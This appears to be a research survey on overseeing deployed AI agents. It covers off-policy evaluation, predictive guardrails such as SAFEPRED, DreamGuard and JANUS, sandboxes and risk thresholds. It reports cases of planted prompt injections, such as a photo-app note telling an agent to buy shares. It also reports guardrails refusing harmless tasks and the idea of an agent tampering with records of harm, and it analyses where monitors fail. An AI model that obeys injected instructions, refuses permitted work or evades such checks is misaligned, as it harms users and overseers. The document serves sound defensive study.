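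*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that such bounds can require impractical amounts of data, and discusses an approximate alternative in which the evaluator draws many new samples from the existing records, recalculates the estimate for each and sees how much the results vary. This needs less data but does not give a strict guarantee. It also works poorly for rare disasters, because the samples cannot include a disaster that is missing from the records.

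A lower bound on a new policy's performance can be used to decide whether to accept it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user set a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of falling below it. Jiang and Li tested a similar rule that picks the candidate with the highest lower bound, but keeps the old policy unless that bound exceeds the old policy's performance. With doubly robust estimates, the rule accepted good policies that it rejected with importance sampling, because the importance sampling estimates were too uncertain. When Jiang and Li supplied only bad candidates, using doubly robust estimates was about as safe as using importance sampling.

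### Actions that nobody has taken

All these methods need overlap, meaning that the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. If no administrator ever deleted the files that the backup program reads, the company has no record of what happens when they are deleted. The direct method will still produce an estimate, but it will be based on records of other kinds of deletion.

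This seriously limits oversight, because the actions without records are often the ones that most need judging, such as new plans from a capable agent and dangerous-looking actions that earlier reviewers blocked.

Thomas and colleagues prove that missing records can only lower the expected result of ordinary importance sampling, provided that outcomes are never negative. An estimate that is too low is cautious if the outcome measures something good, but dangerous if it measures harm.

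Suppose the new policy takes an action that is absent from the records in 10% of cases, and that action has a 30% risk of harm. In the remaining cases it takes familiar actions with a 2% risk. The true overall risk is 4.8%.

| What the evaluator counts | Estimate | Implied risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Harmless outcomes | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| Harmful outcomes, divided by the sum of the weights | 2.0% | 2.0% |

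Counting harmless outcomes treats every unrecorded action as harmful, which is usually the safer mistake. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this protection because it assumes unrecorded actions resemble the recorded ones.

#### Detecting missing overlap

The simplest check is to list the actions the new policy would take and count the similar ones in the records. A few harmless examples are weak evidence of safety. If ten recorded deletions caused no harm, the risk of harm per deletion could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

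The evaluator can also check the average weight, which should be close to 1. In the example above it would be about 0.9, which shows that a tenth of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the records.

The effective sample size shows whether a few records dominate the estimate. Its formula is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 10,000 folder decisions, the effective sample size is 10,000² / (100 × 100²) = 100, the number of recorded deletions. If 999 records had a weight of 1 and one had a weight of 1,024, it would be about 4.

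A low value is a reason to reject an estimate, but a high value is not enough to trust it, because the formula uses only the recorded actions. The value can be high even when the new policy's most dangerous actions are missing from the records.

#### What to do without records

The overseer can use the old records for familiar actions only, and treat unrecorded actions like blocked ones. That means trying low-stakes actions at random and sending the rest to a person or a sandbox.

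When there are only a few relevant records, the overseer can change the policy gradually. Jiang and Li evaluated mixtures of old and new policies, which are easier to assess because they stay closer to the recorded behavior. In the coin-flip example, a mixture that follows the new policy a quarter of the time at each step would take the first option 62.5% of the time. This reduces the largest weight after ten steps from 1,024 to 1.25¹⁰, or about 9. The company could run that mixture, collect new records and then evaluate a larger change. But the overseer first has to exclude the actions that have no records, because even a mixture sometimes takes them.

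### Tests on language models

Overlap is harder to achieve with language models because an action can be an entire piece of text. Even when the new model's answer is only as good as the old model's and differs just in wording, the old model may have had almost no chance of producing that exact text.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured the effect with 4,961 prompts from the public website Chatbot Arena. They used answers from one language model to estimate the quality of other versions, including a larger model, the same model with different instructions, and one told to be unhelpful. They treated GPT-5's ratings of every version's actual answers as the truth. Importance sampling put pairs of versions in the right order only 38% of the time, worse than guessing.

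The researchers then adjusted the weights to make them less extreme. For the version with different instructions, this raised the effective sample size from 0.6% of the records to 95%. Across all versions, the estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. The adjustment had not added any answers of the kind that the new versions would give.

Landesberg and Narayan therefore propose also checking what share of the recorded answers would be typical of the new version. They recommend relying on the records only if that share is at least 70%. The only version to pass was an exact copy of the original model. The copy's weights should all have been 1, which would make its effective sample size 100%. It was only 26% before adjustment, so the calculated probabilities were unreliable.

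In a different approach, the researchers generated new answers with each version and had a cheap AI judge score them, after calibrating the judge on a small set of GPT-5's ratings. This ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The method suits a chatbot because an answer that nobody reads does no harm. An overseer can have a server agent write new commands just as cheaply without running them, but the judge still has to predict what they would do.

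#### Agents that take many steps

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared estimates with real runs on four tests, including online shopping and household tasks in a text game. They created agents of different quality by replacing different shares of an agent's actions, from none to all, with random ones. They measured how well each method ranked these agents on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a complete reversal.

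| Method | Average over six comparisons | Worst comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling, divided by the sum of the weights | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |

On the shopping test, importance sampling ranked the agents in almost the reverse of their true order, so an overseer who trusted it would have preferred agents that clicked at random. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, even though Liu and colleagues supplied the old agent's exact word probabilities, which an outside evaluator would often lack. The scores in the second row are misleadingly high because the computer rounded tiny weights to zero, which created ties.

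Five of the six comparisons had only five agents each, so the individual figures are imprecise. Liu and colleagues also have a competing method, a learned simulator, which averaged +0.82. Still, the failure of importance sampling is what one would expect from the arithmetic of long plans.

#### Records from real users

An evaluator can simplify the problem by judging a few broad choices instead of exact words. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) judged only whether an AI health coach used a tool, such as web search, and whether its answers were short or detailed. The records covered seven students and 280 rated replies.

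Always using a tool had the highest estimated score, 0.30 compared with 0.04 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it scored much worse than never using tools, both on satisfaction and on an objective measure. An overseer who saw only the average would have missed this. The overall lead also depended on how the researchers combined their measures, because never using tools scored higher on the unweighted objective score and on satisfaction separately. These results are early, since the seven users were split into four groups, leaving at least one group with no more than one member, and nobody ran the recommended policy to check the estimate.

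The records also have to include the outcomes the overseer cares about. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) found that off-policy estimates ranked recommendation systems reliably only when the chosen measure of success matched the behaviour in the records. If a company recorded only the disk space each deletion freed, reweighting those records would not reveal the failed audits.

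Who made the choice matters too. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers a setting where users chose which language model to use, and the personal factors that influenced their choice also affected how they judged the model's answers. The paper concludes that a company choosing between models would still need a live trial with random assignment.

Live trials can also give different results from records because people adapt. A company might test a new chatbot on prompts that users sent to the old one, but users may ask the new one different things. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proves that tests on old prompts and live trials measure different quantities, even with unlimited data. A chatbot that handles all the old prompts safely could still encourage users to make more dangerous requests.

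### Making records that an evaluator can use

The most encouraging result comes from records designed for the purpose. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer service agent in a simulated shop. Each time the agent was about to use a tool, such as one that cancels an order, a coin flip decided whether a stronger model would review the action first. The evaluator therefore knew the probability that each action would be reviewed, and no hidden factor could influence which actions were.

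The researchers used 2,280 of these conversations to estimate how much nine review policies would improve the agent's success rate compared with never reviewing. One policy, for example, reviewed only requests for order details. They then ran each policy in 456 new conversations. All nine policies showed an improvement in both the estimates and the new runs, and for eight of them the improvement measured in the new runs fell inside the 95% interval calculated from the records.

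Even when coin flips decide each review, few records follow any one long plan. In a conversation with ten tool uses, only one record in 1,024 would follow a policy of never reviewing. Sawarni and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each review and combined these effects. The resulting intervals are reliable only if the researchers correctly assumed how a review's effect depends on the situation. They did not need this assumption to estimate the effect of a single review with later reviews still random, for which they used a doubly robust method.

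Such estimates can show an overseer where reviews are most useful. In a second test, with a simulated phone, reviewing all actions that involved times and calculations raised the agent's score by an estimated 1.8 points out of 100, but the interval included zero. Reviewing only the tool that converts a date into a timestamp raised it by an estimated 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. The researchers recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial, because when there are dozens of tools, some will look important by chance.

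An overseer who copied this design on real servers would let about half of the agent's actions run without review. That is acceptable for actions the company can easily reverse. For the others, the overseer could review every action once and use the coin flip to decide which actions get a second review. The records would then show how much the second review helps, but not what would happen without the first review.

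## Simulating effects with a language model before the action runs

A language model can make a prediction about an action that nobody has taken before, even though no records show its effects, because the model's training text included manuals, incident reports and forum posts about similar systems. The overseer describes the situation and the proposed action, asks the model what will happen, and uses the answer to decide whether to allow the action. RLHS used simulations like this to give feedback during training, whereas a guardrail uses them to check an agent that is already deployed.

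A prediction of the next state can be correct but omit the effects an overseer needs to know about. For the log deletion, a model might correctly predict that the disk will be 60% full, but that prediction doesn't cover the effect on the audit. Chen and colleagues therefore designed SAFEPRED to compare the predicted effects with written safety policies.

### How SAFEPRED checks an action

Before the task starts, a language model reads the organisation's safety documents, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add one general rule that every action must serve the task. Suppose the list for the company with the full disk includes a rule to keep access records for twelve months.

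Each time the agent proposes an action, the forecaster receives the task, a text description of the current screen, the action, the agent's plan, the policies and the last seven steps. In the log example, the task is to free disk space, the screen shows a disk that is 96% full, and the action is a command that deletes logs older than ninety days. The forecaster does not see the backup program's code if the agent read it twenty steps ago.

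The forecaster then makes two predictions in ordinary language. The short-term prediction covers visible changes. In this case, the old files will disappear and the disk will have more free space. The long-term prediction covers whether the action helps or hinders the task, whether it creates obstacles, and whether anyone can undo it. For the deletion, it might read: "This frees the space the task requires. It is irreversible, and nobody will be able to trace who opened records before the summer."

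Next, the forecaster lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. The deletion violates the rule on access records. Without that rule, the deletion would probably pass, because it serves the task. Chen and colleagues also found that vague policies led to inaccurate risk assessments, even when the forecaster could predict the action's effects.

The risk score comes from this list, and SAFEPRED blocks any action that scores above 0.7. In the four cases that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, every blocked action scored 0.8 and every allowed action scored 0. SAFEPRED blocked an email to a stranger that text planted in a document had told the agent to send. It also blocked a click on a bookmark button that the agent had already clicked several times. The equal scores suggest that the score reflects whether an action breaks a serious rule, not how likely or how large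 the harm is.

If no proposed action passes, the forecaster adds a suggested alternative to its explanation, and the agent revises its whole plan, including the next step. If the new plan for the server is to compress the old logs and move them, the command to compress them violates nothing, scores 0 and runs. Changing the plan also makes the agent less likely to propose the same deletion on the next server.

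The agent gets a fixed number of attempts, but the published algorithm does not specify what happens after the last one. For an action as hard to reverse as deletion, the safest choice is to do nothing and ask a person. SAFEPRED led to a similar result in one published case, where an agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password. The forecaster predicted that the agent would type the word "password". After SAFEPRED blocked the action, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

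### SAFEPRED's results

Chen and colleagues tested SAFEPRED on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max, a larger model, as the forecaster. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may obey planted instructions or make harmful mistakes of its own. WASP contains web tasks with planted instructions. The baselines included a general safety prompt, a prompt listing the policies, and HarmonyGuard, which checks each action against the policies and gives feedback but makes no forecast.

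| Guardrail | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SAFEPRED | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SAFEPRED did best on every measure, but the results provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk and 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. Without a guardrail, the agent violated a policy in only three of those 44 tasks. SAFEPRED and the general safety prompt both prevented all three violations, but with the prompt the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of the long-term tasks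 with SAFEPRED, but no whole number out of 44 gives that percentage. Its other figures imply 11 tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the forecasts. When Chen and colleagues tested several guardrails on labeling recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, SAFEPRED was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. A difference of about one percentage point is unlikely to explain why the agent completed so many more tasks, so the advice and the revised plans probably mattered more. On the long-term tasks, removing either the long-term prediction or the plan revision brought back three violations.

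The checks made each task take about three times as long as it did with no guardrail, roughly the same as with HarmonyGuard.

#### Smaller forecasters

Chen and colleagues tested six models as the forecaster on OS-Harm. With the best two, the agent followed the policies in 98% to 99% of tasks and completed 35% to 38% of tasks. With the other four, it followed the policies in 92% to 94% of tasks and completed 19% to 24%, which is about the same completion rate as with no guardrail. Smaller models without extra training often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous.

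One of those four was SafePred-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained to imitate the forecasts of three larger models. With it, the agent followed the policies in 94% of tasks and completed 23%. These figures probably overstate how well it would do elsewhere, because its roughly 1,500 training examples came from OS-Harm, the benchmark used to test it. The researchers held back a tenth of the examples for validation, but they don't describe keeping the training tasks separate from the test tasks. Even with this advantage, SafePred-8B led the other three models by at most two percentage points in policy compliance and four in task completion, and the agent completed slightly more tasks with one of the others.

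### A cheaper forecast without words

A language model has to process the agent's history again at every step, which becomes slower as the history grows. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the history, updates it after each step and predicts how the proposed action would change the summary. DreamGuard uses a language model only to turn text into numbers.

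From the predicted summary, DreamGuard calculates the risk that the action is itself harmful and the risk that the whole run is heading towards harm. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. The earlier steps look routine, but they make the last one possible. During training, the target for the second risk is 1 at the harmful step and

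e^(−(d − 1)/ρ)

at a step d steps before it, where ρ sets how quickly the warning fades. With ρ = 2, the targets one, two and three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

DreamGuard combines the immediate risk with two running averages of the second risk. Without the weights, values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73, so several lower values can produce a high combined risk. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate risk is high, and holds it if only the combined risk is high.

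DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per check on average. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, it had an F1 score of 96.4%. (F1 combines the share of harmful runs that a system catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) It usually intervened before the harmful step, on average 3.6 steps ahead. But Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from SafetyDrift, and the published percentages suggest the test contained only about 27 harmful runs. On three other benchmarks its F1 score was 75% to 83%, and on one of them it raised false alarms in 29% of harmless runs.

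Lin and colleagues also ran SAFEPRED on SafetyDrift, where it flagged 37% of the harmful runs and 44% of the harmless ones, taking 7.7 seconds per check. They are competitors, and SAFEPRED was designed for a different kind of test, but these figures are still a reason to doubt that its earlier results carry over to other tests.

The design that makes DreamGuard fast also keeps it from identifying the problem for the agent or proposing another action. If it held the log deletion, the overseer would not know whether the problem was the audit or the backup, or whether the hold was a false alarm.

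### Forecasts for phones

An agent operating a phone acts on real accounts, so one wrong tap can make a purchase or delete data. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first checks the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful requests. Before each tap, a model uses a screenshot to predict in words what the next screen will show, then labels the action safe or unsafe. Describing the next screen takes less computation than generating an image of it, and knowing that the next tap will spend money matters more than knowing what the payment page looks like.

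In one test, a note in a photo app contained an instruction for the agent to buy 100 shares of NVIDIA. The untrained version of SeerGuard's model allowed the agent to open the trading app. The trained version identified that the instruction did not come from the user and refused to allow the action.

Yu and colleagues combine two kinds of error into a risk-cost score, which is 0.8 times the share of high-risk tasks the agent completes plus 0.2 times the share of low-risk tasks it refuses. SeerGuard lowered this score from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent based on a small open model. The published scores imply that with SeerGuard the agent completed about 13% of the high-risk tasks, down from 43%, but refused 17% of the low-risk tasks, up from none.

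The forecaster correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. Better prediction did not always mean better detection of risk. Another model, trained only to predict phone screens, answered 71.4% correctly, slightly more than the 70.2% for the general model it was based on. But its F1 score for detecting unsafe runs was 0.594, lower than the general model's 0.667.

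SeerGuard predicts only the next screen. For the log deletion, that screen would show more free disk space, so the model would have to base any warning on the general risk of deleting records.

### Limiting the tools before the agent chooses

The guardrails described so far act only after the agent proposes an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also removes dangerous tools in advance. It runs on the server that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. When the agent requests an action, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. A critical state is harmless in itself, but some available tool could turn it into a disaster. SafeMCP blocks actions that lead to unsafe states and removes the dangerous tools from the list the agent receives at its next step.

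Suppose the server agent asks to log in as an administrator. Logging in does no damage, but it would allow the agent to delete any file permanently. SafeMCP could allow the login and hide the permanent delete command, leaving the agent with tools to compress and move files. The agent then has no deletion to justify, but it also can't delete temporary files that nobody needs.

On ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised the safety score of a GPT-4o agent from 0.42 to 0.99 but lowered its task-completion score from 0.25 to 0.22. The loss was larger with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 while its task-completion score fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The training data used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two of the three test benchmarks, so these results do not show how SafeMCP would handle unfamiliar tools. The SafeMCP paper lists transfer to new domains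 without much local data as an unsolved problem.

### Training the forecast and the verdict together

A forecast can be accurate and still leave out the detail that matters for safety. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, address this by training one model to do two tasks. It reads the run so far and summarises what is likely to happen next. It then reads its own summary and judges whether the run is safe. During training, each forecast receives the reward

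(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

where similarity measures how well the forecast matches what happened, and usefulness is the average reward of the verdicts based on it. Xiong and colleagues had the best results with λ = 0.5.

For the log deletion, one forecast might be "The agent frees the space, checks the disk and reports success". If its similarity is 0.8 but its usefulness is 0.3 because verdicts based on it are usually wrong, its reward is 0.55. Another forecast might include the lost access records but get some routine steps wrong. If its similarity is 0.6 and its usefulness is 0.9, its reward is 0.75.

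Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or the agent behaved unsafely in 7.1% of runs on average, compared with 39.7% without a guardrail and 23.0% with six other guardrails. On a benchmark for long plans, the rate fell from 84.2% to 7.5%. In the one benchmark that measured how many harmless tasks the agent completed, it completed as many as it did without a guardrail.

Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the average failure rate on three of the benchmarks.

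| Version | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% |
| No forecast when judging | 12.3% |
| No training in forecasting | 14.9% |
| Forecasts and verdicts trained separately | 25.4% |
| The true future in place of a forecast | 5.2% |

Separate training did worse than no forecasting training, so adding a forecast does not automatically improve a guardrail. Even when the guardrail was shown the true future, 5.2% of runs were unsafe. Perfect forecasts would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the remaining failures. The rest came from poor judgement or other limits of the system.

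The timing of the judgement also matters. The failure rate was 28.0% when the model saw only the first quarter of each run and 17.5% when it saw the first half. A plan's danger often depends on details that appear later.

### One step at a time or straight to the result

A forecaster can predict the next state, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one. For the log deletion, it might predict that the backup program starts at midnight, compares the logs, finds no changes and copies nothing. A colleague who maintains the program can check each step. But if the forecaster wrongly predicts that the program compares file dates instead of logs, every later prediction will include a backup that doesn't exist.

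Suppose each one-step prediction adds an error of at most ε, and each further step multiplies earlier errors by at most L. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives the limit on the total error after K steps as

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

The table shows this limit as a multiple of ε.

| L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
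| 1.2 | 1 | 26 | 187 |

Errors stay small in systems that tend to return to normal, such as a folder that a program empties every night, but they grow quickly where one mistake leads to larger ones.

A model can instead predict the later effect directly, as SAFEPRED does with its long-term prediction. This avoids accumulating errors over intermediate steps, but the relation between an action and its distant effect is harder to learn. A prediction such as "Deleting these logs may make recovery harder" also gives the colleague no intermediate steps to check, so if it is wrong, nobody can tell where the reasoning failed.

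Whether step-by-step prediction or a single jump is more accurate depends on how far ahead the model predicts. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared the two methods on recordings of robots, predicting up to two seconds ahead. Step-by-step prediction, which needed up to 16 steps, was more accurate up to about one second, and a single jump was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. The horizon at which a single jump becomes more accurate will be different for servers. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found weaker risk forecasts at longer horizons in its diagnostic tests.

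#### A forecast with checkable steps

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines features of both methods. The model reads the starting state and the whole sequence of planned actions. In one pass, it writes a short list of changes for each action, such as "old logs: deleted" or "last successful backup: unchanged". An ordinary program applies these changes to the starting state, so facts that no action affects stay the same. People can inspect the predicted state after every step, but the model never receives one as a new starting point.

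Tests of the new method used a simulated science laboratory, text adventure games and CEO-Bench. When predicting ten steps ahead, it scored 12.3% higher than the best alternative in the laboratory and 9.3% higher on CEO-Bench, and its error in the games was nearly 30% lower. A false fact inserted into the starting state persisted through step-by-step prediction, but its effect faded with the new method.

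They also checked whether predictions changed appropriately when the planned actions changed, and only their model passed. A forecaster that predicts much the same future whatever the agent does cannot help an overseer choose between actions.

The method still has limits as a guardrail. The model uses the changes it has already predicted to predict later ones, so a mistake can affect the predictions that follow. The method also requires the agent's future actions as input, but the agent may not have chosen them yet or may not carry them out as planned.

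*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no existing remedy eliminates accumulating errors. One remedy that helps is returning regularly to observed evidence. An overseer can do this by letting the agent compress one old log, checking the actual result, and making a new forecast before the next step. This works only while each step is reversible, because evidence gathered after a permanent deletion comes too late to prevent the loss.

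### Running the action in a sandbox

A sandbox can replace some of these predictions with observations. On an isolated copy of the server, the company could delete the old logs, move the clock forward to midnight and start the backup program. The company would then see that the program copies nothing, even if neither the forecaster nor any employee had read the code.

Somebody still has to start the backup program, and nothing in the deletion command shows that they should. The company could run every job scheduled for the next month, which takes computing time but doesn't require anyone to guess which program will fail. Testing actions one at a time also leaves later actions unchecked. Zhao and colleagues found that agents still broke safety rules later in their runs after a sandbox had tested individual actions.

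A sandbox contains software, but the log deletion also affects people outside it, such as an auditor who asks for the spring records. A sandbox can replay yesterday's share prices, but those prices will not fall in response when an agent sells a large block of shares. The company can also set the sandbox's clock forward by a year, but the sandbox will not include that year's software updates, new employees or changes in the law.

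Testers can fill these gaps with a simulated auditor or simulated buyers, but their behaviour is another forecast. Guardrail research has the same problem. Xiong and colleagues used a language model to invent the tool results in their training data, and the tests of SafeMCP also used simulated tools. A high score in such an environment shows that the guardrail can handle the simulation, which may differ from a company's real systems.

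The company could run the log deletion in a sandbox to see what happens to the backups and services, then give the forecaster those results and the company's record-keeping rules. The forecaster would then need to estimate only how people will respond, such as whether an auditor will ask for the missing files.

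## Setting the risk level at which an action is blocked

To turn a forecast into a decision, the overseer needs a limit on risk. SAFEPRED's fixed threshold ignores the value of the action and the cost of the harm. The simplest rule that considers both is to block an action when

p × C > B

where p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of the harm and B is the benefit of the action. The highest acceptable risk is therefore B / C. If deleting the old logs saves $1,000 and a failed backup would cost $20,000, the limit is 5%. If the possible harm is a $20 million loss of customer records, the limit for the same saving is 0.005%.

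The limit applies to the risk an action adds compared with doing nothing. A backup can also fail because the disk is full. If the risk of failure is 3% without the deletion and 7% with it, the deletion adds four percentage points and is allowed under the 5% limit.

The overseer can also ask a person to check the action. Suppose a check costs R and always reveals whether the action would do harm. Allowing the action without a check is worth B − pC on average, and checking it first is worth (1 − p)B − R. With a $100 check, the overseer should allow the deletion unchecked if the risk is below about 0.5%, check it if the risk is between 0.5% and 90%, and block it without a check if the risk is above 90%. The exact blocking limit matters less when checks are cheap.

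### Many small risks

An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 0.1% risk, causes ten harms on average. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%.

Ten failed backups may be acceptable if the 10,000 actions are worth more than the $200,000 that the failures cost. For a harm that would destroy the company, the overseer needs to limit the total risk across all actions. To keep the chance of such a harm at or below 1% over 10,000 actions, the overseer can block any action with a risk above one in a million. This works even if the risks are related, because the chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate risks.

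When the risks of separate actions are related, the harms tend to occur together. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deletions, and there is a 0.1% chance that the backup program has a flaw that makes every deletion harmful. The average is ten harms, the same as if each deletion had its own independent 0.1% risk, but it now comes from a 0.1% chance of 10,000 harms. Pausing after the first failure would prevent most of them if the failure shows up before the agent has finished.

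A uniform limit sets aside much of the total allowed risk for actions that carry almost none. The overseer can instead keep a risk budget and subtract the predicted risk of each action it allows. If 9,900 routine actions have a risk of one in 100 million each, together they use about a hundredth of a 1% budget. The other 100 actions can then have a risk of about one in 10,000 each, a hundred times the uniform limit. When the budget runs out, the overseer sends every further action to a person.

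In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues set separate risk limits for a single output and for the whole deployment. They warn that many acceptable outputs could add up to an unacceptable total risk, and leave it to the designers of each system to show that the limit on single outputs enforces the limit on the deployment.

Very low limits are also hard to check against experience. An overseer would need to see about three million similar actions cause no harm to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million. For most serious harms, the overseer has to estimate the risk from a model of how the harm would happen, and that model may be wrong.

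### When several theories fit the data

Suppose the forecaster has not read the backup program's code but has four theories of how it works. The forecaster considered them equally likely at first, but past backups have made some more plausible than others.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of a failed backup if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The program compares file dates | 90% | 0.1% |
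| It reads only recent logs | 8% | 2% |
| It reads all the old logs | 1.9% | 60% |
| It shuts down if any log is missing | 0.1% | 99% |

The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.5%, which is below the 5% limit, so the overseer approves the deletion. The average is the right figure if the weights are right. But if the third theory is true, the overseer has approved an action with a 60% risk.

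In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one such theory is right, but that we don't know which. A majority vote among the theories may go against the right one, so an overseer who wants a guarantee should use the theory that predicts the most harm. However, some conceivable theory predicts disaster for almost any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore consider only theories that remain plausible given the data. They measure plausibility by the Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to a theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data.

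#### Independent data

The simpler version of their result assumes that each observation comes separately from the same unchanging process. For a proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest value of

P(theory given the data) × P(harm given the action and the theory)

and blocks the action if the risk under that theory exceeds the limit. In the table, the third theory has the largest product, 1.9% × 60% = 1.14%, so the guardrail uses a risk of 60% and blocks the deletion.

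With enough independent data, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable one. Any other theory has a lower probability, so it can be chosen only if it predicts a higher risk than the true theory does. The chosen risk is therefore at least as high as the true risk. However, the theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so the overseer cannot tell whether the guarantee already applies.

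#### Dependent data

An agent's data are rarely independent, because what it learns changes what it does next. An agent that never deletes old logs, for example, may never find out whether the backup program reads them. The true theory may then never become more probable than the others, so the guardrail has to keep several theories.

It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The estimated risk is then

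the highest P(harm given the action and the theory) among the theories kept

and the guardrail blocks the action if this exceeds the limit.

| Method | Theories counted | Estimated risk | Decision at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | All four | 1.5% | Allow |
| Worst case, α = 5% | First two | 2% | Allow |
| Worst case, α = 1% | First three | 60% | Block |
| Worst case, α = 0.05% | All four | 99% | Block |

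The guarantee holds because data seldom make a true theory look very implausible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. When this holds and α is smaller than that product, the true theory stays among those kept, so the true risk never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. Here each theory had a prior of 25%, so 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05 × 25% = 1.25%. An α of 1% meets this condition, but 5% does not.

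Both versions require the list of theories to be countable, meaning that its entries could be numbered, and to include the true theory with a prior above zero. They also assume that the guardrail computes the probabilities correctly. Even then, the guarantee covers only the estimate of the risk. An action with an estimated risk of 4% can still do harm, and the risk accumulates over many actions, so the overseer also needs to limit the total risk.

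### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. Ten features allow 1,024 possible lists, and each list was a theory. If a payoff exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent therefore had a reason to choose the most dangerous options, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

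For comparison, one guardrail was given the true theory. It prevented nearly all explosions when the risk limit per action was low enough, but explosions were common at a limit of 10%. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The guardrail that used the weighted average caused no explosions at low limits. At higher limits it allowed frequent explosions and generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth. The worst-case guardrail depended heavily on α:

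- With α close to 1, it kept little more than the most probable theory and rarely rejected an action. Explosions were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at a 10% limit early explosions began to lower it.
- With α close to 0, it kept many theories and rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α in between, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

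The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the worst-case rule with a low α, although the data here were dependent.

The researchers also measured how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Since each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing for α above about 0.1%. For larger values, the estimates were still high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk, so checking only the overall rate would have missed the errors that matter most.

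The same method could help against an agent that tampers with the evidence of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records show it. The two fit the data equally well until the first time the records are wrong, so a guardrail with a small enough α will very probably keep both. If the overseer counts tampering as a harm, the theory about harm can lead the guardrail to block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the theory about the records would fit the data better.

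### A predictor that vetoes actions

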